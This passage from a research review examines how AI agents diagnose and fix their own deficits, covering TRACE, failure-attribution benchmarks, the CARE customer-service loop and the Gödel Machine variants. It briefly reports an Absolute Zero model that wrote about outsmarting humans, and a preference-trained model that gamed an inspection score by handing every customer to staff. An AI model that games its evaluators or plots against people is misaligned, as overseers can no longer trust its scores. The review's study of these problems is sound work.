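Kang and colleagues gave GEPA the capabilities that TRACE had found, so comparing the two doesn't test the choice of targets. It shows that training on those capabilities worked better than describing them in the prompt. AWM is a better comparison because it trains on synthetic tasks without diagnosing the agent. One TRACE adapter beat AWM by only about three tasks out of 164, and one adapter trained on all four capabilities beat it by about four. The large improvement came from keeping the adapters separate and adding the gate. Training a gated set of adapters on capabilities that the analysis had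 rejected would show how much the choice of targets contributed.

Kang and colleagues also tested TRACE on SWE-bench Verified, where it beat the best rival by 8.4 points with the first model and by 2.8 with the second. OpenAI and Epoch AI now regard this benchmark as flawed, so the results are useful only for comparing methods.

TRACE names a deficit before it trains. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) skip that step in *RetroAgent* because they consider changes in capability hard to measure directly. They instead use progress within a task, such as finding the right product even if the purchase fails. After each episode the agent estimates the share of subtasks it completed, φ, and receives a bonus of max(φ − Φ, 0), where Φ is the best average success rate it has previously reached on that task. RetroAgent did better than GRPO on all four benchmarks they tried. But the bonus compares partial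 progress with complete successes. An agent that always completes 80% of a task but never finishes it has Φ = 0, so it receives a bonus of 0.8 every time without improving. The bonus also doesn't identify a capability for a planner to work on, although the agent does write down lessons.

### Successes that lack something necessary

TRACE's definition implies that the second fraction in the gap should always be zero, because if a capability is necessary for a task, no success on that task can lack it. In the example the fraction is 5 out of 50, so each of those five episodes must be mislabelled. The agent may have retrieved the right record without the labeller noticing, or the task may not have needed the record, in which case the label should have been NA. The episode may also have been wrongly counted as a success, because the verifier checked the amount of the refund and not who received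 it.

With perfect labels, the gap would be the share of applicable failures that lack the capability. Subtracting the rate among successes helps account for labelling mistakes, much like Mohammadi's correction for a judge that flags correct episodes. Suppose the labeller never misses a real lack but wrongly reports one in 10% of the episodes where the capability is present. The usual correction for a judge's mistakes then gives a true rate among failures of (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.56, or about 17 of the 30 applicable failures instead of 18. This correction would be inadequate if the labeller could tell which episodes had failed and looked harder for faults in them.

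The analysis identified three of the four capabilities in all ten runs on τ²-Bench, and the fourth, tool-calling precision, in eight. This suggests that random variation has little effect on the results, but a model with a steady bias could be just as consistent.

The formula can't calculate a gap for the clearest deficits. An agent that can't read scanned receipts at all will fail every refund that depends on one, which leaves no applicable successes and makes the second fraction 0/0. Whoever implements the formula needs a rule for this case, such as treating the fraction as zero.

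A large gap can also come from the mix of tasks. For example, the agent may be curt when requests are complicated, and complicated requests may fail more often for reasons unrelated to tone.

| Kind of request | Successes lacking polite tone | Failures lacking polite tone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Complicated | 7 of 10 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| All | 12 of 60 (20%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

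Tone makes no difference within either kind of request, but across all requests the gap is 0.35 and the coverage 0.55, so TRACE would keep politeness as a target. Comparing successes and failures on similar requests, or on repeated attempts at the same request, would remove this error. Such comparisons correct only for differences between tasks that somebody has thought to allow for.

### Deficits that always occur together

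Suppose the agent opened the wrong record and skipped the refund policy in the same 18 failures, and never did either in a success. The two deficits then have the same gap and the same coverage. Kang and colleagues write that contrasting successes with failures disentangles overlapping deficits. That contrast can help when the deficits sometimes occur apart, but here they always occur together, so the episodes give no basis for separating them.

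The separation matters because the planner has to decide what to fix. Someone could find out what to fix by rerunning the failed episodes from just before the first mistake and correcting one thing at a time. The table shows how those reruns would turn out under each of five explanations that fit the original episodes equally well.

| Explanation | Supply the right record | Force the policy check | Do both |
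|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong record causes the failure | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| The skipped check causes it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Either mistake is enough to cause it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| It takes both mistakes to cause it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Something else causes it | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the notation of causal inference, the logs give P(failure | wrong record, no check). The planner needs P(failure | do(right record), no check), where "do" means that somebody supplies the right record instead of waiting for the agent to find it. If the agent never found the right record while skipping the check, more logs of the same behaviour will not provide this probability.

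Training an adapter is a kind of intervention, since one can train record retrieval alone and see which failures disappear. But testing a diagnosis this way takes a lot of compute, and a synthetic environment may also teach other things, such as more careful tool use, that could explain why the failures disappeared.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to meet this standard whenever they blame an agent's behaviour on something earlier in the episode. They would restore the agent's working state partway through, change only the suspected part of the history and let the agent continue. They argue that researchers cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it by reading a finished transcript. They cite ChainSWE, an experiment in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one project. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a clean copy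 of the project, but only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Many of the later failures therefore came from earlier damage, and a planner that attributed each one to poor bug-fixing would have misdiagnosed them.

Such reruns can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, restored each one five times and continued with a fixed script. The five copies always matched one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it made every copy match the original. The final score never changed and no language model took part, so the experiment doesn't show that the fault would alter a diagnosis. But it gives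 a reason to compare a restored run with the original before trusting it.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution is the narrower task of finding where an episode went wrong and, if several agents took part, which one was responsible. A common test is Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed episodes from teams of agents. Annotators marked the decisive step in each, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

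The simplest methods ask a language model to read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or keep halving it until one step remains. Deng and colleagues compared these with DeFA, which first maps how each step used the results of earlier ones and then traces how suspected mistakes spread. The table shows their results with the model GLM-5.2, in percent.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
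|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 |
| Repeated halving | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 |

Other recent methods reach similar levels. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% for the exact step, and *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0% on automatically generated teams and 29.1% on hand-built ones. According to *FALAT*, a larger model is not enough on its own, since the strongest unaided model scored only 38.8% and 18.9%. Training for the task helps, and *AgenTracer* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on replayed episodes and deliberately inserted faults, that did better on Who&When than much larger general models.

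Tracing how mistakes spread seems to matter in DeFA. When Deng and colleagues removed only the links that show this, leaving the candidate steps unchanged, exact-step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Long episodes, where a person would most want help, remain a problem. DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time on episodes of 33 to 130 steps.

Reading the whole log at once usually gets close to the decisive step, almost as often as DeFA does. That may be good enough for a person who will look through the surrounding steps, but it is less useful to an automatic planner. In the film example, steps 16 and 19 are only three apart, but blaming one would lead to work on reading tables and blaming the other to work on counting.

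The labels themselves are open to dispute. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to a failure in 289 episodes. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who expected a web search would blame the step where an agent began writing code, while another would accept the code and blame a later bug. The paper concludes that language models are much better at attribution than Who&When suggests, and that a benchmark that accepts only one answer per episode marks other reasonable answers wrong.

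Their criticism of the definition has merit. If an agent makes two mistakes and either is enough to make the task fail, correcting only one doesn't make the episode succeed, so no step is decisive. If the task fails only when both mistakes occur, correcting either one is enough, and the definition selects the earlier one only because it came first. In and colleagues instead rank steps by how many experts blame them. This gives a planner a reasonable order in which to check the steps, but agreement among people who have read the same log doesn't test whether correcting a step would change the outcome.

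*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the dispute by creating failures with known causes. Each of its 12,326 episodes exactly replays a successful one until the researchers inject an error. They keep an episode only if the error makes it fail, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, and they label each error as one of 18 kinds. On 300 of the text episodes, DeFA found the exact step where the error occurred 80.3% of the time, but named the right kind of error only 41.0% of the time. Reading the whole log at once identified the right kind 28.0% of the time.

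The kind of error is closer to what a planner needs than its location, because knowing that step 16 went wrong doesn't show whether the agent misread a table or invented a fact. So even when each failure has a known cause and attribution finds it fairly well, it is still hard to determine what the agent does badly. This is likely to be harder for real failures, because they can have several causes.

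### Whether imperfect diagnoses help

A diagnosis can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Deng and colleagues tested this with Trace2Skill, a system that reads an agent's past episodes and writes reusable instructions for later tasks. They replaced only its failure analysis, using DeFA instead. After learning from 100 spreadsheet tasks, agents using DeFA were 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate on 100 new ones than agents using the original analysis. Because only the diagnosis changed, this is more direct evidence for the value of diagnosis than TRACE's benchmark results, though it covers only spreadsheet tasks.

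Hu's (2026) Carnegie Mellon thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, studies agents that see each task only once and add what they learn to a playbook in their prompt. The playbook helped on AppWorld, a benchmark of related tasks that reuse the same apps. On Toolathlon, which is harder and more varied, the agents did no better overall than agents that learned nothing.

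To find out why, Hu audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents frequently failed, checking the benchmark's inner workings against what the agents had done. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, though he had picked tasks with many failures, so this doesn't mean that most of Toolathlon is faulty. In 35 of the 74, the evidence also supported a fault in the agent. In the other 39, the audit found no confirmed fault for the agent to learn from.

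## Choosing what to work on next

A batch of failed episodes usually yields more diagnosed deficits than anyone can fix before the next release. Planning means dividing a limited resource among them, which may be engineers' time, computing power for training, or the number of changes a team can test properly. Using it on a hard problem leaves less for the easy ones, so every planner ranks deficits by some rule, even if the rule is unwritten.

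### Coverage, cost and harm

Suppose a customer-service agent has three known deficits. It loses track of what the customer wants in long conversations (A), it sends badly formatted dates to its tools (B), and it pays some refunds to the wrong person (C). Its other failures have scattered causes. For each deficit, let s be its share of all failures, p the probability that an attempted fix works, c the cost of the attempt, and h the harm from one failure, counting an ordinary failure as 1.

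| Deficit | s | p | c | h | Failures removed per unit of cost (s × p / c) | Harm removed per unit of cost (s × p × h / c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long conversations | 40% | 20% | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: date formats | 15% | 80% | 2 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C: misdirected refunds | 10% | 90% | 2 | 10 | 4.5 | 45.0 |

The simplest rule is to pick the deficit with the largest s, which is A. Kang and colleagues rank TRACE's capabilities this way, by coverage. The rule ignores how much work a fix takes and how likely it is to succeed. That may matter little in TRACE, where every capability gets one synthetic environment and one adapter, but it matters a lot when one fix takes an afternoon and another takes three months.

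B removes the most expected failures per unit of cost. Weighting each failure by its harm puts C first instead. C would come first even without the other two factors, because s × h is 100 for C, 40 for A and 15 for B.

Ranking by a ratio works well when each project is small compared with the budget. With a budget of 10 units, B and C together would use 4 and remove an expected 21% of failures, while A alone would use all 10 and remove an expected 8%. If C were not on the list and A had a 50% chance of success, B would still have the better ratio, but fixing it would leave 8 units, too few for A. Using all 10 on A would remove an expected 20% of failures, against 12% for B. A planner with a few large projects should therefore compare combinations of projects that fit the budget.

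The values of p and c are guesses about work that nobody has done yet, but some of them don't affect the choice. Even if a fix for A were certain to work, it would remove only 4.0 points of failure per unit of cost, less than B, so there is no reason to estimate its chances more precisely unless a lower-cost fix turns up. The choice between B and C depends on h, and C is better if a misdirected refund is more than about 1.33 times as bad as an ordinary failure.

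No measurement of the agent can determine h. A company can add up the money it sent to the wrong people, but it must still decide how that loss compares with the annoyance of thousands of customers who had to repeat themselves. Comparing costs requires a similar judgment when one fix needs computing power and another needs the only engineer who understands the payment system. Ranking by coverage (s) alone is also a judgment, because it treats p, c and h as equal for every deficit. Two teams with identical problem signals can reasonably choose different targets because the weights that determine the ranking are value judgments, and more accurate judges would not make them agree.

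### Learning progress and learnability

Research on curiosity in machines offers a way to estimate the chance of improvement from the system's own record. If e(t) is the error rate on some kind of task at time t, learning progress over a recent period Δ is

LP = e(t − Δ) − e(t)

and the system practises whatever has the highest LP.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed an early system that learns to predict its surroundings and is rewarded by the expected rate at which its predictions become more reliable. It gains no reward from random noise or from anything it has already mastered, because its predictions there don't improve. A reward for large prediction errors would have drawn it to the noise, where the errors never shrink. In a partly random artificial environment, the design could outperform earlier systems that explored by methods such as random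 search.

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) applied the idea to robots, which sought out the situations where they were learning fastest. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) sorted such rewards into types, including knowledge-based rewards, which depend on how well a system predicts events, and competence-based rewards, which depend on how well it achieves goals. A later survey, *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, gives an example of a knowledge-based reward that is proportional to the improvement in prediction. An agent that learns to predict which refunds it will fail to process still can't process them, so choosing a capability to improve is closer to the competence-based type.

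Suppose failures from B fell from 60 per thousand requests to 45 and then 30 over the last two rounds, while failures from A and C stayed level. Learning progress then favours B. The formula gives A and C the same score of zero, even if several attempts to fix A have failed and nobody has tried to fix C. A planner that relies on the formula must therefore try neglected deficits now and then, or it will never start on them.

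Learnability uses the current success rate instead of the trend. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to invent programming tasks and to solve them, with no tasks written by people. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from information about the others. Running the code checks that the task is valid and that the answer is right. To score a proposed task, the system attempts it n times and calculates the share of successes, r. The reward for proposing the task is

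- 0 if r = 0 or r = 1
- 1 − r otherwise

As in TRACE's training, the model learns little from tasks it always or never solves. Between those extremes, the formula gives harder tasks a higher reward. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved four times earns 0.5. But if a task is very hard, all eight attempts may fail, and the reward is then zero. For a true success rate r and n attempts, the average reward is (1 − r) − (1 − r)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this peaks when the model solves the task about 26% of the time, which is slightly harder than the 30% to 60% that TRACE aims for in its practice tasks.

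The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. The learnability reward's contribution is less clear. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The score fell further, to 43.8, both when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks and asking for different ones, and when they removed one of the three task types. Task variety seems to have mattered at least as much as setting the right difficulty.

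The reward also doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. A planner that used learnability alone for the customer-service agent could spend months on solvable puzzles that no customer will bring. The output of such a system is also worth inspecting for safety. Zhao and colleagues found that a version built on a Llama model occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and they call for further work on safety-aware training.

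### A production loop for customer service

These rules assume that someone has already identified the deficits and established that they are the agent's own. In a live service, both are uncertain, and customers keep arriving while the improvement loop runs. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes working and improving capability as two interacting loops, in which learning must not disrupt the agent's ongoing responsibilities.

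*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta's customer-service agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The team wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own cheaper 31-billion-parameter model, CARE-31B, which would keep learning from its mistakes across seven regions.

The first version, V0, learned by imitating logs of the incumbent's work. The rule for allocating the training budget already mattered, because one kind of request made up 37.8% of the conversations in an early sample. The team divided the budget equally, first among groups of regions and then among kinds of request, and redistributed any share that a small category could not fill to the others. If three categories have 10, 40 and 200 usable conversations and the budget is 100, equal division yields 10, 40 and 50, while a split in proportion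 to traffic yields 4, 16 and 80. Choosing equal division is another value judgment, because it gives rare requests more weight than their numbers would.

An external frontier model then inspects CARE-31B's conversations around the clock. It receives the dialogue, the tool results, the order and the relevant rules, but not which version of the model was serving, which experiment the conversation belonged to or how anyone had rated it. Jiang and colleagues call this evidence blinding. The verdict h must depend only on the evidence ξ, so h(ξ, μ) = h(ξ, μ′) for any hidden information μ and μ′. Otherwise the inspector could learn to mark down a version with a bad reputation.

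Detailed review takes a lot of resources, so a screening step first gives each conversation a suspicion score. The loop then reviews the conversations with the strongest evidence of a fault, those near the screening threshold, and a sample of rare or low-scoring ones. Choosing only the highest scores would keep the loop focused on the kinds of fault the screener already detects. The sample gives the loop some chance of finding problems that show no obvious signs.

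For each selected conversation, the inspection system writes a record of what the customer wanted, what the agent did and which rule it may have broken. A separate reviewer challenges the record. The conversation then ends in one of four terminal states:

- **Bad:** the reviewer confirms a fault and the evidence is complete.
- **Expected:** the agent behaved correctly.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence does not settle the matter.
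- **Fail:** the review or its software broke down.

Only bad cases can lead to training. Jiang and colleagues say that inconclusive and unexamined conversations count as neither failures nor passes. But these conversations stay in the denominator of the confirmed-bad rate, so if the confirmed faults are real, the rate is a lower bound on the share of faulty conversations.

Careful review can show that an apparent failure is expected behaviour. In one conversation from Saudi Arabia, the agent never told a frustrated customer whether a refund was coming, and it displayed an order from a different restaurant. The tool that identifies orders had found nothing, and in that situation the procedure allowed the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. A first review rejected the analysis of this conversation, but a second accepted the agent's behaviour as expected.

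In the other conversation, the customer named one restaurant, but the agent looked up an older order from another. When the customer corrected it, the agent showed the same wrong order again. The reviewer confirmed a fault, but its source was less obvious because the tool had kept returning the old order.

**Attribution.** The next step is to find what caused the confirmed failure, because the model may not be at fault. Where possible, the external model replays the conversation, changing the model, the procedure and the tools one at a time, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend. The owners of a faulty procedure or prompt revise it, and engineers repair a broken tool or harness. If the inspection was wrong, the team discards the verdict and recalibrates the inspection. Only faults in the model's own decisions become training data. Without this step, the loop could teach the model to work around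 a broken tool, and that habit might do harm after engineers fix the tool.

**The first wrong decision.** For each fault in the model, the loop cuts the conversation at

t* = min{t : aₜ ∉ A*(hₜ, c)}

where aₜ is the agent's action at step t, hₜ is everything it could see then, and A* is the set of acceptable actions under c, the procedures, tools and instructions in force at the time. Later steps are discarded because a corrected agent would never have reached them. If the earliest defect lies in a tool, the case goes to repair, even if the model made mistakes afterwards.

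Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the smallest correction to that one decision, and an independent verifier accepts or rejects it. The correction may use only what the agent could have known. For example, if a tool reported "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the kitchen was still preparing the food, the correction may remove the unsupported claim but may not add an order status that emerged later.

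**Self-distillation.** CARE-31B does not copy the corrected reply. It writes a fresh reply to the original request, while a frozen copy of the same model acts as its teacher. The teacher's prompt also contains the diagnosis, the mistaken reply and the verified repair. At each token of the student's reply, the loss is

ℓₜ = max(0, Σ q(v) [log q(v) − log p(v)])

where q is the teacher's probability for token v, p is the student's, and the sum covers the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. Training reduces this loss by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Where the extra information makes no difference to the teacher, the two start out almost identical and little changes.

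CARE has no formula that ranks deficits like A, B and C. Its priorities come partly from what the inspection system selects and partly from limits on repetition in the training data. The team typically kept at most two examples of each repeated pattern of handing a customer over to staff and at most five of each formulaic comforting reply, but it kept every distinct compound error. This is close to the opposite of coverage, because a very common fault gets little more training than an uncommon one. The final round used just 280 examples.

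**The gate.** The candidate next faces 559 simulated cases, generated from the current procedures and then frozen. A simulated customer knows only what a real one would have seen. A simulated business system changes an order only when the agent actually takes an action, so merely claiming to have issued a refund has no effect. A case passes if the agent took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the business records in the right state. The inspection procedure then examines the same conversations for faults, including poor wording and language errors, which the simulation ignores. The two results form a score,

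S = ½ [simulation accuracy + (100 − confirmed-bad rate)]

which must be at least as high as the deployed version's. The candidate must also hold up against the incumbent with real customers, and a person must approve the release, which leaves the formal authority over releases with people.

### What five rounds achieved

| Version | Simulation accuracy (%) | Confirmed bad cases (%) | Combined score | User satisfaction compared with incumbent (points) |
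|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 (incumbent) | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | – |

Satisfaction is the share of rated conversations that received four or five stars, measured while both models served customers. V5's lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), so Jiang and colleagues claim that it matches the incumbent. V5 also cut the median reply time by 27.7%. Fully replacing the incumbent lowers the serving cost per order by 70.5%, excluding research, storage and extra operations staff.

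The team also changed the harness between versions. Jiang and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison with the incumbent, because both models received each change at the same time. But Fan and colleagues found that a harness change can help one model and not another, so the effects may not cancel out.

The gate's formula also contains a value judgment, because it weights simulation accuracy and confirmed bad cases equally. V5 scored 1.07 points lower than V4 on accuracy and 2.14 points higher on bad cases. If the team had weighted accuracy more than twice as heavily as bad cases, V4 would have stayed in service.

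The ablations compared three ways to learn from so few examples, each starting from V4 and using the same repairs. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the corrected reply, made it emit tool calls without stopping, and the model failed a one-case check before the full test. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer the corrected reply to the mistaken one, made it hand customers to human staff in the first turn, and it passed 15.1% of simulated cases. The model trained with self-distillation passed 94.1%.

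Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to updating the whole model on a few hundred fixed texts. The same kind of fine-tuning had worked for V0 on about fifty times as much data. The experiment doesn't rule out a gentler version, such as one that trains a small adapter. A method that can learn safely from 280 examples would let a planner target rare faults, which may never supply thousands.

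They also compared four versions of the self-distillation loss. Narrowing the sum from 128 tokens to 32 raised the combined score by 1.00. Removing the floor at zero raised it by 0.73 when the sum covered 128 tokens. No comparison isolated the effect of the direction in which the loss measures the gap between teacher and student. Each version had between 10 and 16 confirmed bad cases, from review batches that the team had not finalised in the same way, so the small differences in these counts mean little.

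### Why one score moved more than the other

From V0 to V5, confirmed bad cases fell by 69%, from about 36 to 11 out of 559. Failures in the simulation fell only from 7.0% to 5.9%, as passes rose from about 520 to 526. A ceiling on simulation accuracy can't explain the difference, because V0 was about equally far from a perfect score on both measures. A rough calculation that treats the runs as independent puts the fall in bad cases at nearly four standard errors and the rise in passes at less than one. The fall in bad cases is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in simulation accuracy could easily be noise.

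This is partly because the scores measure different things. The training examples came from faults that inspection had confirmed in live conversations, and some of those faults, such as a formulaic reply to an upset customer, don't affect whether a simulated case passes. Training on these examples should therefore improve the inspection score more than the simulation score.

But the same inspection method both finds the failures used for training and scores the trained model. The team keeps the training and test conversations separate, which prevents CARE-31B from memorising the answers. Evidence blinding prevents the inspector from favouring a version by name. Neither measure removes a bias in the method itself. If the inspector wrongly treats a harmless habit as a failure, training can raise the score by removing that habit, as with the short refund messages in the earlier example. A real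 fault that the screener misses stays out of both the training data and the score.

This also weakens the comparison with GPT-5.4. CARE-31B's confirmed-bad rate is less than half of GPT-5.4's, but only CARE-31B had been trained on this inspector's verdicts.

The failed preference-optimisation model shows that an agent can score well on inspection while serving customers badly. Its confirmed-bad rate was 1.88%, slightly better than V5's, because it immediately handed customers to staff and so made few decisions that an inspector could criticise. V5 passed 94.1% of simulated cases, so it clearly wasn't handing customers over nearly as often. A milder shift towards caution could still have lowered both V5's accuracy and its confirmed-bad rate.

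V5 also had the best combined score of the four loss variants, all evaluated on the same frozen test. Choosing the best variant with the same test used to measure its performance tends to overstate that performance. This can't explain most of the fall in the confirmed-bad rate, since even the worst of the four had a rate of 2.87%, well below V4's 4.11%.

Customer ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on the inspector, and they didn't track the inspection score. From V0 to V1, confirmed bad cases fell by about a third, but satisfaction fell further behind the incumbent's. From V1 to V4, the satisfaction gap narrowed by more than eight points, though the inspection score hardly changed. Ratings were sparse in the early periods, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the inspection score is wrong. Satisfaction eventually matched the incumbent's, which suggests that the loop improved the service,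 or at least didn't improve its inspection score in ways that left customers less satisfied.

These results don't show how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from the shared method. The safest conclusion is that V5 makes fewer of the mistakes this inspection procedure detects. Human annotators could show how far the improvement extends to other mistakes by reading the same conversations without knowing which version produced them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet reported such a calibration against human annotators in the service's several languages. They also have not measured how closely the simulator resembles real customers.

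### Keeping diagnosis outside the model

CARE-31B supplies the experience and the teacher for its own training, but it does not diagnose its own mistakes. Jiang and colleagues keep inspection, attribution and repair outside the model because they expect a model that diagnoses itself to reinforce its own errors. Similarly, in MetaRSI-v1, two copies of one model can agree on the same false answer.

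The external model has separate weights that the loop cannot alter, but its errors may not be independent of CARE-31B's. V0 learned from GPT-5.4's conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol writes the repairs, and Jiang and colleagues give GPT as an example of a model that does the inspecting. A blind spot shared by GPT models could therefore pass through every stage. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how accurate attribution is, although its errors feed directly into training.

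To close the loop further, Jiang and colleagues suggest that CARE-31B could propose its own repairs, subject to the same verifier. They reason that the verifier keeps the loop grounded, whoever writes the proposal. They also suggest improving the evaluator alongside the agent, and letting the model continue a simulated conversation after a repaired decision so that it learns to recover over several steps. Inspection, attribution and verification would stay external, so CARE-31B would write its own corrections but would still not choose which failures it learns from.

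## Testing whether a capability has improved

After a loop makes a change, someone has to check whether the system improved. "Improved" can mean that the system scores higher on the episodes that prompted the change, does better on unseen tasks that need the same capability, or has become better at making further improvements. Suppose a customer-service agent keeps opening the wrong customer records. Each change below produces one of these results without the other two.

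| Change | Old failures | New requests that need a record | Later rounds of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note giving the right record for each failed request | Now succeed | No better | No better |
| A search that tolerates misspelt names | Still fail, because they involved two customers with the same name | Better | No better |
| A tool that shows the agent where two episodes first differ | Still fail | No better | Better, because diagnoses are more accurate |

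A planner that reran only the old failures would keep the note and discard the other two.

An unchanged agent would complete some of its failed tasks on a rerun. If it completes 60% of its tasks and fails the rest purely by chance, it will complete about 60% of the failed tasks on a second attempt. A fair check therefore includes rerunning the unchanged agent on those tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

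Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the underlying model stays fixed. The process starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or replace whole files. It then repeats five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of working children lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
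2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add, such as viewing a file by line numbers.
3. The proposal becomes a programming task. The parent implements it in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
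5. Any child that compiles and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The diagnosis in this loop uses little evidence. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), each modification is typically based on one agent's record of one failed task, whereas TRACE compares many successes and failures. *Hyperagents* (2026) adds that people wrote the procedure that generates the proposals, and the agent cannot change it.

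The lenient rule for joining the archive turned out to be useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A rule requiring each agent to outscore its parent would have excluded both.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agents solved these percentages of tasks. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

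| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

In one version of the system, the starting agent makes every change, so the coding agents can improve but the improver can't. The full system beat this version by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The version with the fixed improver still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24, so more than half of the improvement did not require a better improver. The 10-point difference on Polyglot is also only five tasks out of 50.

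Zhang and colleagues also report a more direct measure of the improver. In the full system, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. The evolved agents therefore seem to have been better at modifying an agent without breaking it, but this doesn't show that they chose better features to add.

The new features carried over unevenly to other settings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best SWE-bench agent also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the model was changed on Polyglot, the gains were just over one point, from 32.0% to 33.3% with one Claude model and from 35.6% to 36.8% with another. Zhang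 and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot results barely support this.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. SICA relies on the same assumption. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested it and found that an agent's own score was only weakly related to how good its descendants became.

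Their alternative uses the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every a′ in C(a)

where C(a) is the clade of agent a when the search ends, U is the share of tasks an agent solves and E is the expected value. In words, an agent is worth as much as the best agent its line is expected to produce. Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent counts, tests are repeatable, finding proofs uses none of the budget and every modification costs the same.

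CMP isn't known in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by dividing the number of tests the whole clade has passed by the number it has taken. Suppose agents P and Q each have two children, and every agent takes 60 tests. P passes 30 and its children pass 24 and 27, while Q passes 24 and its children pass 33 and 36. P scores higher than Q, but the estimate for P's clade is 45%, compared with 52% for Q's. To choose which agent to expand, the machine randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade, based on its passes and failures, and picks the agent whose clade has the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so those clades still get chosen sometimes.

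Wang and colleagues compared the predictors by calculating how well each one correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) use measures of an agent's own performance. The weighted figures count predictions more heavily when they are based on more tests.

| Correlation on | Clade estimate | DGM's measure | SICA's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
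| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
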